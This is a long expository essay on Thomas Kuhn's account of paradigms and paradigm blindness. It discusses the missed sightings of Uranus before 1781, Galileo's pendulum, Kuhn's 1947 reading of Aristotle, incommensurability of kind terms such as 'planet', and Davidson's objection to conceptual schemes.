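# Paradigm blindness: can researchers detect the assumptions that shape what they observe?

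## What Kuhn said about paradigms and normal science

Scientists in the same field share many beliefs about what kinds of thing exist, which instruments to trust, and which questions are worth a career. They seldom state these beliefs because nobody around them disputes them. If one is false, it can shape what the whole field looks for and reports, and colleagues are unlikely to point it out. Can the people who hold such an assumption notice it, and does any procedure help them?

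Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how such assumptions work in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962, with a postscript from 1970). Kuhn took a doctorate in physics at Harvard, then became a historian and philosopher of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* traces this change to a summer day in 1947 when Aristotle's physics suddenly made sense to him. He argued that researchers in a mature science work within a paradigm, a framework they absorb during their training and rarely examine. Phenomena that do not fit it, he wrote, "are often not seen at all". Later writers call this failure "paradigm blindness", in which people miss a shared assumption because they hold it too. Kuhn did not use the phrase, and he saw the condition more favorably than the word "blindness" suggests.

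### Two meanings of "paradigm"

In grammar, a paradigm is a pattern to copy, as when a student of Latin uses *amo, amas, amat* to conjugate *laudo*. Kuhn borrowed the word for a scientific achievement that other scientists take as their model. Such an achievement solves some problems well enough to draw people away from rival schools, and leaves them others to solve. Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity is one of his examples. Before Franklin, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters, and each school could explain some effects but not others. Afterwards, researchers had a common starting point. Scientists follow a paradigm more loosely than students follow a Latin verb pattern. Kuhn compared it to a judicial decision under common law, which later judges extend and sharpen as new cases arise.

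Kuhn's book also used the word "paradigm" in other ways. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic critic, counted at least twenty-two uses, which Kuhn reduced to two in the postscript. An *exemplar* is a concrete solved problem from which students learn to see and solve new ones. Students meet exemplars in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters. A *disciplinary matrix* is the whole set of commitments that members of a scientific community share. It includes formulas that nobody in the group questions, such as f = ma; models, such as the picture of a gas as tiny billiard balls in random motion; values, such as a preference for accurate numerical predictions; and exemplars, the idea Kuhn thought more important philosophically.

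The original text defined a paradigm as what a community shares, and a community as the people who share a paradigm. To avoid this circularity, Kuhn proposed identifying the community first, through its members' training, journals, conferences and citations, and then asking what they have in common. Communities identified this way are small, typically about a hundred specialists. Their members can disagree about things that look fundamental from outside. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared the laws of combining weights but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

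Lydia Patton argues in a chapter of Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018) that many commentators mistake paradigms for theories. A theory consists of statements, which researchers can test one by one. Newton's *Principia* contains a theory, but it served as a paradigm because readers also learned from it how to approach problems and represent what they were studying.

In 1935 the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck called something close to this a "thought style", a directed way of perceiving that members of a scientific group share. Patton notes that Kuhn also drew on Fleck's account of "vademecum" science, the settled handbook knowledge through which newcomers enter a field.

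### Puzzles, anomalies and crises

Kuhn called research that builds on a paradigm without questioning it *normal science*, and he thought that most scientists spend almost all their time on it. He likened it to solving puzzles. A puzzle has a solution, and rules limit what counts as one. For example, a child who arranges jigsaw pieces into a prettier picture than the one on the box has not solved the jigsaw. Similarly, someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light must use accepted optical theory to show that its readings are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing.

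Because everyone assumes that the puzzle has a solution, they blame a failure on the scientist rather than the paradigm. Kuhn quoted the proverb that a poor carpenter blames his tools. This is one way an assumption can go unnoticed, since people suspect it last when an experiment goes wrong.

An *anomaly* is a result that the paradigm did not lead researchers to expect and cannot easily accommodate. Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because he noticed an unexpected glow on a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus. At least one other investigator had seen the glow earlier but discovered nothing. Anomalies are always present, and a scientist who stopped to examine every one would finish very little. Ordinary work resolves most of them. For example, a discrepancy between Newton's theory and the moon's motion lasted sixty years before Clairaut traced it to faulty mathematics.

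Some anomalies make researchers lose confidence in a paradigm because they resist the best people in the field, touch something fundamental, or block a practical use. Kuhn called this state a *crisis*. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance, phlogiston, that escapes from the burning body. They had long known that some metals gain weight when roasted, but this troubled few of them. As they weighed more carefully and learned to collect gases, they found more such cases. Chemists patched the theory in different ways, and by the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of it as there were chemists working on gases.

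A *scientific revolution* follows when the community replaces its paradigm with an incompatible one, here Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies take up oxygen. Kuhn held that scientists never give up a paradigm because of anomalies alone, but only when they have a rival to replace it. In the postscript he loosened this sequence a little, calling crisis the usual prelude to a revolution and adding that a new instrument or law from another specialty can cause the crisis.

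In Kuhn's account, researchers working within a paradigm notice that something is wrong well before they see which assumption is at fault, and some never identify it. Joseph Priestley collected the gas we call oxygen before Lavoisier did, but he took it for common air with less phlogiston than usual and held that view for the rest of his life.

### Incommensurability

Mathematicians call the side and the diagonal of a square incommensurable because no unit measures both exactly. Kuhn and his Berkeley colleague Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes three kinds of incommensurability. Methodological incommensurability means that people in different paradigms judge by different standards and disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Perceptual incommensurability means that what scientists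 observe depends partly on what they already believe, so observation cannot provide neutral ground between paradigms. Semantic incommensurability means that the two sides use the same words with different meanings, and neither can fully translate what the other says.

Theories can still be compared, just as we can still say that a square's diagonal is longer than its side. In the postscript, Kuhn sketched a procedure in which the two parties treat each other as speakers of different languages, find the terms that cause trouble between the groups but not within them, and learn to predict what the other side would say about the same thing. This can reveal a researcher's own assumptions, but it requires a partner who does not share them. Kuhn did not expect the procedure to be used much. He wrote that most people find translation threatening and that it is foreign to normal science.

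Scholars disagree about how deep the difficulty goes. Moti Mizrahi, who edited the volume in which Patton writes, has argued that Kuhn had no good argument for incommensurability, and other critics hold that any two paradigms share some common measure. Patton uses an invented example to defend a more modest, practical version of incommensurability. A scientist who learned about electricity from fluid-filled jars looks around her laboratory for a battery, sees a stack of dry cells and reports that there are no batteries. She could use the cells if she changed how she works. If either Patton or the critics are right, an outsider has a fair chance of showing insiders what they have missed.

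### Why a paradigm is hard to state

Kuhn thought that working scientists were "little better than laymen" at describing the foundations of their own field because of the way they learn it. Students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly, but cannot solve the problems at the end. They overcome this difficulty when they see a new problem as *like* one they have already solved. Knowing the formula f = ma is not enough to show them the likeness, because it takes a different form in each problem: mg = m(d²s/dt²) for a falling stone, mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²) for a pendulum, and something hardly recognisable for a gyroscope. After solving enough problems, students group situations as their teachers do.

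They have gained a sense of similarity, which Kuhn denied amounts to a set of rules. He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had observed that people use the word "game" without difficulty although no list of features fits all games and only games. Games resemble one another as members of a family do. The question "Similar with respect to what?" has no complete answer. Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot put fully into words, "tacit knowledge".

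A critic can write down a premise, doubt it and test it, but a sense of similarity provides no list of premises to work through. Kuhn suggested that recognising a likeness may be as involuntary as a heartbeat. Someone who applies a rule could have broken it or tried another, but someone who simply sees that two things are alike has no alternative in view. They deliberate only afterwards, when something about the thing they saw looks odd.

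His evidence for all this was indirect. As a historian, he could identify a community's standard solved problems fairly easily, but searching for its shared rules frustrated him because some members would almost certainly have rejected any rule, however he phrased it. This is only weak evidence that no rules exist. He called the knowledge itself systematic and open to correction, and he was experimenting with a computer program to study it. He also observed that scientists argue about their rules when their standard solutions stop looking secure. Such debates are frequent before a field has a firm paradigm, almost disappear during normal science, and return around revolutions. So scientists usually already know their field is in trouble by the time they work hard at stating its assumptions.

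### Where an assumption can act

An assumption can enter research at several points, and how easily anyone could detect it depends on where it enters. Kuhn's examples fall into four groups, though he did not group them this way.

Kuhn argued that two people who look at the same thing from the same place receive nearly the same stimuli but may have different sensations, because education partly shapes how stimuli become sensations. In a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave trails, a layman sees droplets and a physicist sees the tracks of electrons. Such differences can go unnoticed for a very long time. Kuhn pointed out that nobody had noticed colour blindness until John Dalton described it in 1794. He meant the claim about sensation literally, as a hypothesis for experimenters to test, but his talk of "seeing" electric currents was a metaphor that he said would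 eventually have to go.

The words scientists use can also carry assumptions. An investigator asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation, but the chemist said yes, because helium behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Neither had reason to question his own use of the word until someone asked the other the same question.

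Assumptions are harder to detect when they determine which problems and measurements researchers choose, because the result that would contradict them is never produced. Priestley and Lavoisier both examined their new gas with a standard test for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. From experience, they expected common air to leave one volume and any other gas to leave more. The new gas left about one volume, so both men took it for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left. By using fixed proportions, both men had assumed that no gas behaves as oxygen does. For a similar reason, nuclear fission went unrecognized for nearly five years. Chemists who bombarded uranium tested mainly for heavy elements,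 and to extract those elements they added barium, which was itself one of the products of fission, to the solution.

Standards of judgement determine which questions need an answer. Chemists who believed in phlogiston had asked why the metals are so alike, and had an answer. Lavoisier's chemistry discouraged the question, and chemists lost the answer too. Questions about the qualities of substances came back into chemistry in the twentieth century. Researchers who work under the new standards find a loss like this hard to notice, because the old question no longer seems worth asking.

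Of the four, the measurement is the most likely to help someone without special insight. Priestley never doubted phlogiston, and he did not need to doubt it to change a proportion.

### Shared assumptions and personal bias

A personal bias varies from one researcher to another and skews results in its direction. Kuhn mentions several such influences, including nationality, temperament and reputation. The British Association once rejected a paper on electrodynamics by the eminent Lord Rayleigh when his name was accidentally left off, then accepted it with profuse apologies once the name was restored. Colleagues with different leanings can spot such a bias, and disagreement among them is a sign of it.

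When critics accused Kuhn of resting science on private intuition, he replied that the intuitions he meant belong to a group, which has tested them and passes them on to novices in training. People with the same training can therefore check one another's work honestly and still approve the same mistake, because they share the assumption behind it. A field could remove all its members' personal biases and keep its shared assumptions.

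Values fall between the two. Scientists agree that theories should be consistent and simple, but they apply these values differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected normal science to resolve it. Kuhn thought these differences in judgement helped the group. If everyone treated every anomaly as a crisis, research would stop, and if nobody treated any anomaly as one, there would be few or no revolutions. Individual differences may be what first exposes a shared assumption, which is a reason to be careful with methods that reduce them.

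### Commitment or dogma?

Kuhn defended the narrowness of normal science. Commitment to a paradigm lets a community stop arguing about foundations and study a small part of nature in detail it would otherwise never attempt. It also helps researchers notice anomalies. Kuhn held that novelty usually appears only to someone who knows precisely what to expect, so a more exact paradigm makes its own failures easier to detect. Resistance to change helps as well, because a field that does not abandon its paradigm easily will pursue only fundamental anomalies.

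The argument is strong for results that clash with a precise prediction. It is much weaker for assumptions that determine which measurements people make, because a measurement that nobody makes cannot contradict a prediction. Kuhn's cases are also necessarily ones in which somebody eventually noticed the assumption. The historical record omits assumptions that nobody has noticed, so it cannot show how many there are.

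Karl Popper, who held that science depends on attempts to refute its own theories, was appalled by Kuhn's account of normal science. He described Kuhn's normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination and called the type "a danger to science and, indeed, to our civilization". His ally John Watkins compared Kuhn's scientific community to a religious one. Less hostile readers have given similar descriptions without the alarm. Alan Chalmers writes in his textbook that normal scientists must be uncritical of their paradigm, and Alexander Bird describes normal science as "high on dogma".

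Samuel Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that Kuhn's text does not support reading normal science as dogmatic. The word "dogma" and its relatives occur only twice in *Structure*, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. On Schindler's account, scientists commit themselves to a paradigm because it has solved problems that its competitors could not, and past success gives them reason to expect more. They tolerate anomalies for the practical reason that every theory has some. He also asks why scientists would ever change paradigms if they were dogmatic.

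Some of Kuhn's statements are hard to reconcile with Schindler's reading. Kuhn wrote that students accept theories on the authority of teacher and text. Schindler answers that this concerns students, who cannot yet judge for themselves. Kuhn also titled a 1961 talk "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". Schindler replies that "dogma" there means deep commitment, and that Kuhn later refused to let anyone reprint the paper. In 1965 Kuhn would attend a London conference only if the organisers removed "dogma" from his session's title.

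Schindler is more convincing about motives, since Kuhn does give scientists good reasons for their loyalty, than when he treats the phrase "accepts without question" as a remark about education. In Kuhn's sentence, the scientific community accepts its past solutions without question, and the postscript likewise describes mature groups as taking their foundations for granted. People can have excellent reasons for relying on something and still not examine it. Priestley and Lavoisier had long experience behind their test for the goodness of air, and the test misled them both.

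## Uranus before 1781: can a scientist notice a change in what he sees?

In the tenth chapter of *Structure*, "Revolutions as Changes of World View", Kuhn argued that scientists cannot notice when a new paradigm changes what they see. His first historical example is the planet Uranus.

### How astronomers missed a planet

Kuhn wrote that astronomers, including several of the best observers in Europe, recorded a star at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 in places where Uranus must have been. The historian Eric Forbes, in *The Pre-Discovery Observations of Uranus*, counts 22 such sightings. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, made six of them, and Pierre Charles Le Monnier in Paris made twelve. Le Monnier recorded the planet on four successive nights in January 1769 without noticing that it had moved.

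William Herschel, a musician in Bath who built telescopes in his spare time, began a systematic search for double stars in 1779, hoping to use them to measure the distances to stars. On 13 March 1781 he noticed an object that looked larger than the stars near it. Herschel wrote in *Account of a Comet* that he knew from experience that stronger magnification enlarges a planet's disc in proportion but not a star's. He raised the magnification from 227 to 460 and then to 932, and the object grew in proportion while the nearby stars did not. Four days later it had moved, and he announced that it was a comet.

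In Kuhn's account, astronomers spent months trying to fit Uranus's motion to a comet's orbit before Anders Lexell suggested that the orbit was probably a planet's. But Bennett's *Herschel's Scientific Apprenticeship and the Discovery of Uranus* quotes a letter of 4 April 1781 in which the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, already wrote of a "comet or new planet". Once astronomers accepted Lexell's suggestion, Kuhn wrote, their world held "several fewer stars and one more planet".

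### Why a convert says "I was mistaken"

Psychologists can show that someone's perception has shifted because they can check it against an external standard. A person looking at the duck-rabbit drawing can switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit while holding the same sheet of paper, so she knows the drawing hasn't changed. When psychologists briefly show people trick playing cards, the experimenter knows which card it was and can tell them. Kuhn argued that without such a standard, nobody could conclude anything about different ways of seeing.

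A scientist can check what he sees only with his eyes and instruments. If some higher authority could show him that his vision had shifted, he would take his data from that authority instead, and his vision would become a problem for other people to study. He also cannot switch at will between the old way of seeing and the new. Physicists once treated light sometimes as a wave and sometimes as a particle, but they took this as a sign that something was wrong, and they stopped when wave mechanics gave them a single account.

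Converts to a new paradigm therefore do not report a change in what they see. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the moon among the planets. An astronomer who goes over to Copernicus says that he mistook the moon for a planet. He does not say that he used to see a planet and now sees a satellite, because that would imply that the old system had once been correct. Kuhn concluded that historians have to look for indirect evidence in how scientists behave, such as what they start to find with instruments they already had.

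A person whose vision had never changed would also say "I was mistaken". Kuhn's argument explains why scientists would not report such shifts if they took place, but it gives no reason to think that they do. He conceded that the psychological experiments are only suggestive, so the case for these shifts depends mostly on the behavioural evidence.

The best evidence comes from astronomy. Western astronomers first recorded changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens in the half-century after Copernicus proposed his system. Chinese astronomers, whose cosmology allowed for such changes, had recorded new stars and sunspots centuries earlier without telescopes. Better equipment cannot explain the European discoveries either, because late sixteenth-century observers repeatedly found comets travelling through regions reserved for the planets and stars using traditional instruments, some as simple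 as a piece of thread. But we cannot tell from the records whether astronomers were seeing something new or had seen such things before and not thought them worth following up.

Kuhn also suggested that Uranus prepared astronomers to find the asteroids, twenty of them in the first half of the nineteenth century, though he called the evidence equivocal. A rival explanation is that astronomers knew where to search. Smith writes in *The Impact on Astronomy of the Discovery of Uranus* that the planet greatly influenced the acceptance of the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets. The rule leaves a vacant place between Mars and Jupiter, where most asteroids orbit, so astronomers could have found them without any change in how they saw. Kuhn knew of this explanation but thought the historical record made it hard to accept.

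### Galileo's pendulum

Kuhn's other main example is a weight swinging on a chain. Aristotle's followers believed that a heavy body naturally moves towards rest at a low point, so they saw the weight as falling with difficulty. Galileo saw a body that came close to repeating the same motion for ever. Kuhn credited this partly to Galileo's training in the medieval theory of impetus, which held that whoever sets a body moving implants in it a power that keeps it going. Nicole Oresme had used the theory to analyse a swinging stone in much the same way two centuries earlier.

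The two views lead to different measurements. An Aristotelian would have recorded the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest, and he could not have derived a law of the pendulum from any number of these measurements. Galileo recorded weight, radius, angle and time per swing. Kuhn admitted that the comparison might be fanciful, since the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones.

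Kuhn denied that Galileo was simply the more accurate observer. Galileo reported that a pendulum takes the same time for a full swing however wide the swing, up to 90 degrees from the vertical. In fact wider swings take longer, and a pendulum released at 90 degrees takes about 18% longer than one making very small swings.

A pendulum one metre long takes 2.01 seconds for a small swing and 2.37 seconds for a swing of 90 degrees, so ten swings at 90 degrees would take about three and a half seconds longer. Air resistance narrows a real swing and reduces the difference. At 30 degrees the difference is under 2%, which is much easier to miss.

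Kuhn thought that Galileo's paradigm made the pendulum's regularity almost visible to him, so that he saw more regularity than there is. That may be right, but anyone who timed a wide swing carefully could have caught the error, and Kuhn himself wrote that the normal science stemming from Galileo "had to eradicate" it. The people who corrected Galileo worked in his own tradition and still saw the swinging weight as a pendulum.

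### A better telescope and the old categories

Kuhn compared Uranus to the trick playing cards because it did not fit astronomers' categories of star and comet, and they saw it differently once they had a third. But Herschel discovered it using the old categories. On the first night he described it in his journal as "a curious either nebulous star or perhaps a comet", and he called it a comet throughout the paper read to the Royal Society on 26 April.

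Herschel's advantage was his telescope. Hoskin, in *The Georgian Star*, reports that neither Maskelyne at Greenwich nor Thomas Hornsby, the professor of astronomy at Oxford, could tell the planet from an ordinary star with their professionally made instruments. Even after Herschel told them that something unusual was there, they took some time to work out which object he meant. The French comet hunter Charles Messier wrote to Herschel that he could not conceive how Herschel had come back to it several times, since one had to watch it for several days to see that it moved. If skilled observers who knew what they were looking for could not see the disc, we don't need a paradigm to explain why Flamsteed did not see it.

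Kuhn gives another example of the same pattern. Seventeenth-century electricians watched bits of chaff rebound or fall from the electrified bodies that had attracted them. Only one person, whom everyone ignored, saw this as electrical repulsion before Hauksbee built a large apparatus that greatly magnified the effect.

Le Monnier's failure is harder to blame on equipment, because he had recorded the motion in his notebooks. He wanted a reliable catalogue of stars for observing the moon, and Forbes explains that he had no need to compare their positions from one day to the next. Even a comparison might not have helped him much. Going by the positions Forbes lists, the time at which the planet crossed Le Monnier's instrument shifted by about five and a half seconds over the four nights, and his recorded times were often wrong by several seconds. Uranus had also just passed the point where its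 apparent motion reverses, so it had stayed in nearly the same place for weeks.

Astronomers who took Uranus for a star had little reason to check whether it had moved, because stars keep their places. Their assumption prevented a measurement, just as Priestley's belief about air kept him from changing the proportions in his test.

Herschel's belief that he had found a comet may have affected his measurements. He recorded the width of the disc as just under 3 seconds of arc on 17 March and just over 5 by the middle of April, and he concluded that the comet was approaching. In fact the Earth and Uranus were moving apart that spring, and the planet never looks wider than about 4 seconds. Herschel described another possible cause of the error in a footnote. He had found that a very small object looks slightly smaller in a telescope at first than it does once the observer is used to it. Nobody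 understood the effect well enough to correct for it, so he left his figures as they were.

Herschel noticed a change in what he saw without an experimenter telling him. He had trained his eyesight by using higher magnifications than he found comfortable, and Bennett quotes his remark that seeing is "in some respect an art, which must be learnt". But practice did not free him from every expectation. In 1776 he turned a new telescope on the moon and at once took what he saw for woods. In one of the first astronomy books Herschel read, James Ferguson had described a universe full of inhabited worlds and imagined rational creatures on the moon.

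### Seeing or interpreting?

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote that there is "more to seeing than meets the eyeball". He rejected the common view that observers such as Flamsteed and Herschel see the same object and interpret it differently. *Are Physical Theories Incommensurable?* (Solanki, 2022) retells his example, in which Tycho Brahe, who thinks that the Earth stands still, and Johannes Kepler, who thinks that it moves, watch a sunrise together. Brahe notes that the sun climbs above a stationary horizon, and Kepler notes that a moving horizon dips below the sun.

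Yet if the two men measured the angle between the sun and the horizon at the same moment, they would write down the same number. Solanki also reports an objection by James Bogen and James Woodward, who hold that scientists test theories against phenomena they infer from data, not against the raw data. This objection settles little, since the inference may itself depend on theory. Solanki concludes only that one can argue that theory shapes observation in particular cases, and that nobody has shown it does so in all cases.

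Kuhn thought that the usual view, that a revolution changes only how scientists interpret their observations, was neither entirely wrong nor a mere mistake. But he argued that interpretation requires fixed data, which scientists on opposite sides of a revolution do not share. A paradigm determines what counts as a datum, which instruments can collect it and which concepts apply to it. Galileo interpreted observations of a pendulum, while Aristotle interpreted observations of a falling stone. Measurements do not solve the problem, because scientists choose them for what they promise to add to an accepted paradigm. Kuhn also thought that nobody had come close to inventing a neutral language for reporting observations. He admitted that he had no developed alternative to the usual view and could not fully give it up.

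Kuhn's strongest evidence comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists counted salt water and glass as compounds, so experiments could not have led them to the law that compounds contain fixed proportions of their ingredients. John Dalton assumed that atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios, and he did not consider a process purely chemical unless the proportions were fixed. Chemists had recorded the two oxides of carbon as 56% and 72% oxygen by weight. After Dalton they wrote that one weight of carbon combines with either 1.3 or 2.6 weights of oxygen, which made the two-to-one ratio obvious. Some measurements changed too. Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter, had measured the corresponding ratio for the two oxides of copper as 1.47 to 1, but Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. Chemists took almost a generation to bring the figures into line, and Kuhn concluded that the data themselves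 had changed.

The carbon figures do not support him. Simple arithmetic turns 56% and 72% into 1.3 and 2.6, so chemists before and after Dalton had the same data and arranged them differently. The copper figures did change, but the true ratio is 2 to 1, and Proust had measured it badly. Dalton's theory gave chemists a reason to suspect the old measurements and repeat them.

The records of Uranus allow a more direct test. Once astronomers had a rough orbit for the planet, Johann Bode in Berlin began searching old catalogues for stars that had since gone missing. One of Flamsteed's and one of Tobias Mayer's turned out to be Uranus. Astronomers used both to calculate its orbit, after correcting Flamsteed's figures for errors in his clock and quadrant.

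The old positions of Uranus, recorded when astronomers took it for a star, did not agree with the new ones. Joseph Delambre blamed Mayer, who he thought had mistimed the observation by four seconds, perhaps on a cloudy night. Forbes points out that Mayer had observed about a hundred stars that night, some of them very faint. Alexis Bouvard could not reconcile the two sets of observations, so he based his 1821 tables on the newer ones and left the discrepancies for later astronomers to explain. Urbain Le Verrier returned to nineteen of the old positions in his study of the planet's motion, and predicted the position of an unknown planet that was pulling Uranus off course. He sent the prediction to Berlin, where astronomers found Neptune on 23 September 1846. Calculations that include Neptune's pull match the old positions to within about 12 seconds of arc, less than a hundredth of the width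 of the full moon.

Flamsteed misidentified what he saw, but his numbers were good enough to use 150 years later, so at least in this case there were fixed data to interpret. Kuhn could accept much of this, since he wrote that after a revolution a scientist "is still looking at the same world" and keeps most of the old instruments. He also chose examples from astronomy because its reports use relatively neutral terms. The position of a point of light is about as neutral as an observation can be, and records in other sciences may not survive a change of theory so well.

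In *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, Kevin Davey accepts that scientists come to see things differently but rejects Kuhn's account of how. He objects that the duck in the duck-rabbit drawing turns into a rabbit suddenly and without thought, whereas a scientist reasons his way to a new view. He draws on Hanson's account of how Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars. Kepler tried a circle and then several ovals, and found serious problems with each. He had apparently thought of an ellipse early on and rejected it, and found it reasonable only after the other shapes had failed. Davey compares this to making out a face in a blotchy picture by guessing that one patch is an eye, finding nothing that could be the nose, and guessing again. On this view, scientists can hold an old assumption provisionally and find out whether it survives. Kuhn denied this, holding that interpretation can develop a paradigm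 but never correct it.

The events of 1781 look more like Davey's account. Maskelyne wrote to Herschel on 23 April about "the present Comet, or planet, I don't know which to call it", adding that he had not yet seen a tail. In November Herschel thought the object might be a link between comets and planets. In February 1782 Hornsby still expected it to prove a comet. These men knew they were undecided between two categories and said so. But it was easy for them to consider one more planet, and Kuhn called this only a minor change of paradigm. Davey's evidence for a larger change is the case of Kepler, which depends on Hanson's reconstruction of how Kepler reasoned.

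Le Monnier recognised three of his own sightings of Uranus after the discovery. Bouvard later went through the fifteen notebooks and brought the total to twelve. Le Monnier had written down the planet's position but not its appearance, so his notes could show him that he had mistaken it for a star, but could not help him decide whether he now saw it differently.

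## Kuhn reads Aristotle: learning to think in an abandoned framework

Flamsteed's positions for Uranus were still useful after 150 years because a position means much the same thing to any astronomer. An argument in words is harder to reuse, because its terms may look the same to a modern reader but have changed their meaning. Kuhn ran into this difficulty in the summer of 1947, when he tried to read Aristotle's *Physics*, and he dated his project on scientific revolutions from then.

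### The summer of 1947

Kuhn was a graduate student in physics when James Conant, the president of Harvard, invited him to help with a course that taught science through its history. He had to lecture on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics, so he wanted to know what Galileo and Newton had started from. In *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, Wray reconstructs the episode from Kuhn's recollections. Kuhn read Aristotle to find out how much mechanics the Aristotelians had known and how much they had left for the seventeenth century to discover.

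The Aristotelians seemed to have known very little mechanics, and much of what they wrote about moving bodies was wrong. Kuhn had assumed that science grows by accumulation, but nobody could have built Galileo's mechanics on theirs. Their errors were also hard to reconcile with the rest of Aristotle's work, because he was a fine logician and a careful observer of animals.

One day Kuhn was sitting at his desk with the *Physics* open when the fragments in his head "fell into place together". Aristotle suddenly seemed a very good physicist, though of a kind Kuhn had never imagined. Kuhn had overlooked that the book's subject was change in general, and that what we call mechanics was at most a special case. He had asked his two questions in Newton's vocabulary, so he could only get answers in that vocabulary.

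Kuhn later drew on this experience when he advised students to start reading an important thinker by looking for the passages that seem absurd and asking how a sensible person could have written them. Once those passages make sense, he told them, others that they thought they understood may change their meaning.

Kuhn did not publish a full account of the episode until 1977, and the pencil and the window appear only in a second account, ten years later. Wray compares these details to the scene-setting that ethnographers use to win a reader's trust. By the time he published these accounts, Kuhn had been writing about sudden changes of view for decades, so his memory is weak evidence that the change was sudden. While preparing the lectures he also read Alexandre Koyré's studies of Galileo, and he later credited Koyré and the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy with teaching him to recognise the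 coherence of other people's systems of thought. Wray still thinks Kuhn got the idea of scientific revolutions from Aristotle, partly because Kuhn did not meet most of the other historians he thanked in *Structure* until 1949 or later.

### What "motion" covered

The Greek word translated as "motion" covers any change from one condition to another. Aristotle has one theory for a stone falling, a child growing up, an iron bar warming and a sick man recovering. Newton treats steady motion in a straight line as a state that a body stays in until something disturbs it, so it needs no cause, whereas Aristotle treats motion as a change of state. If we read Aristotle as talking about Newton's kind of motion, his search for a cause that keeps a moving body going looks like an elementary mistake. But it is reasonable to look for a cause that keeps a sick man's recovery going.

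Kuhn found that the other terms fitted this one. On his reading, the permanent ingredients of Aristotle's universe are qualities, such as heat and colour, which a neutral matter takes on to form particular bodies. Position is another quality, so a stone changes when it falls just as it changes when it warms. Since a quality has to belong to some matter, there can be no position without matter. In his 1987 account, Kuhn concluded that an Aristotelian would find empty space as contradictory as a square circle.

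A reader who kept the modern meaning of any one of these words would misunderstand the others. Correcting Aristotle by adding empty space to his universe would also mean changing what he meant by position, matter and motion. Kuhn later argued that this is why students learn many scientific terms in clusters. In Newton's physics, for example, nobody can fully grasp "mass" without "force", or either without the law that connects them.

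Byrne (2020), in *Kuhn, Paradigms, and Aristotle's Physics*, argues that Kuhn misread Aristotle. A body's qualities go with it when it moves, but Aristotle wrote that its place stays behind, since otherwise another body could not take that place. Aristotle's *Categories* also lists place and quality separately. If Byrne is right, Kuhn's argument about empty space fails, although Aristotle rejected empty space for other reasons. Kuhn's point about "motion" still holds, because Aristotle counted changes of quality, size and place as three kinds of motion.

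Kuhn believed that some readings of a text are better than others, and that coherence is the sign of a good one. His own reading of Aristotle was coherent but conflicted with what Aristotle wrote. So the feeling that a text finally makes sense does not prove that someone has recovered an old framework, though other readers can check the reading against the texts, as Byrne did.

### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

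*Structure* had described the gap between paradigms as a difference in standards, perception and meaning. In his 1990 address *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn admitted that he had not always understood incommensurability properly, and he now traced it to classification. He focused on *kind terms*, the words for sorts of thing, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet", and called a community's structured set of them its *lexicon*.

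Kind terms obey what Kuhn called the *no-overlap principle*. Two kinds may share members only if one includes the other. All spaniels are dogs, but no dog is also a cat. If explorers find an animal that seems to belong to two separate kinds (Kuhn's realistic example is the duck-billed platypus), they have to redraw part of the classification rather than simply add a name.

Ptolemy's astronomy had seven planets: the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus had six, because he removed the sun and the moon and added the Earth. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose a Copernican tells a Ptolemaic astronomer that planets travel around the sun. Using his own meaning of "planet", the listener would take this to mean that the sun travels around itself and that the moon travels around the sun, but not that the Earth does.

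We might try to solve the problem by using both words, say "planet-P" and "planet-C". Kuhn's principle rules this out, since Mars would be both and neither kind includes the other. As first stated, the principle would also rule out ordinary overlapping kinds, such as dogs and pets. Kuhn later limited it to terms that contrast with each other, so that "male" and "horse" may overlap but "horse" and "cow" may not. The two senses of "planet" do contrast, because an astronomer who calls Mars a planet-P expects it to circle the Earth, and one who calls it a planet-C expects it to circle the sun.

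On this account, only some terms fail to translate. Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* that when critics pressed him, Kuhn did not defend the claim that whole paradigms are untranslatable. By 1982 he was claiming this of only a handful of terms. The two astronomers mean the same thing by "Mars", "night" and "angle", and can compare their predictions of where Mars will be on a given night. Howard Sankey likewise argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that we can compare what two theories claim even when we cannot translate one into the other.

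### Davidson's objection

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson denied that we can make sense of people who have a conceptual scheme different from our own. He first tied schemes to languages. If we can translate what someone says into our language, we share a scheme, so a different scheme would need a language we cannot translate.

Davidson first considered a complete failure of translation. To recognise sounds as speech, we have to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions, and we cannot do this in any detail without translating the words. We also cannot say that a language is mostly true but untranslatable, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, to explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and this translates it.

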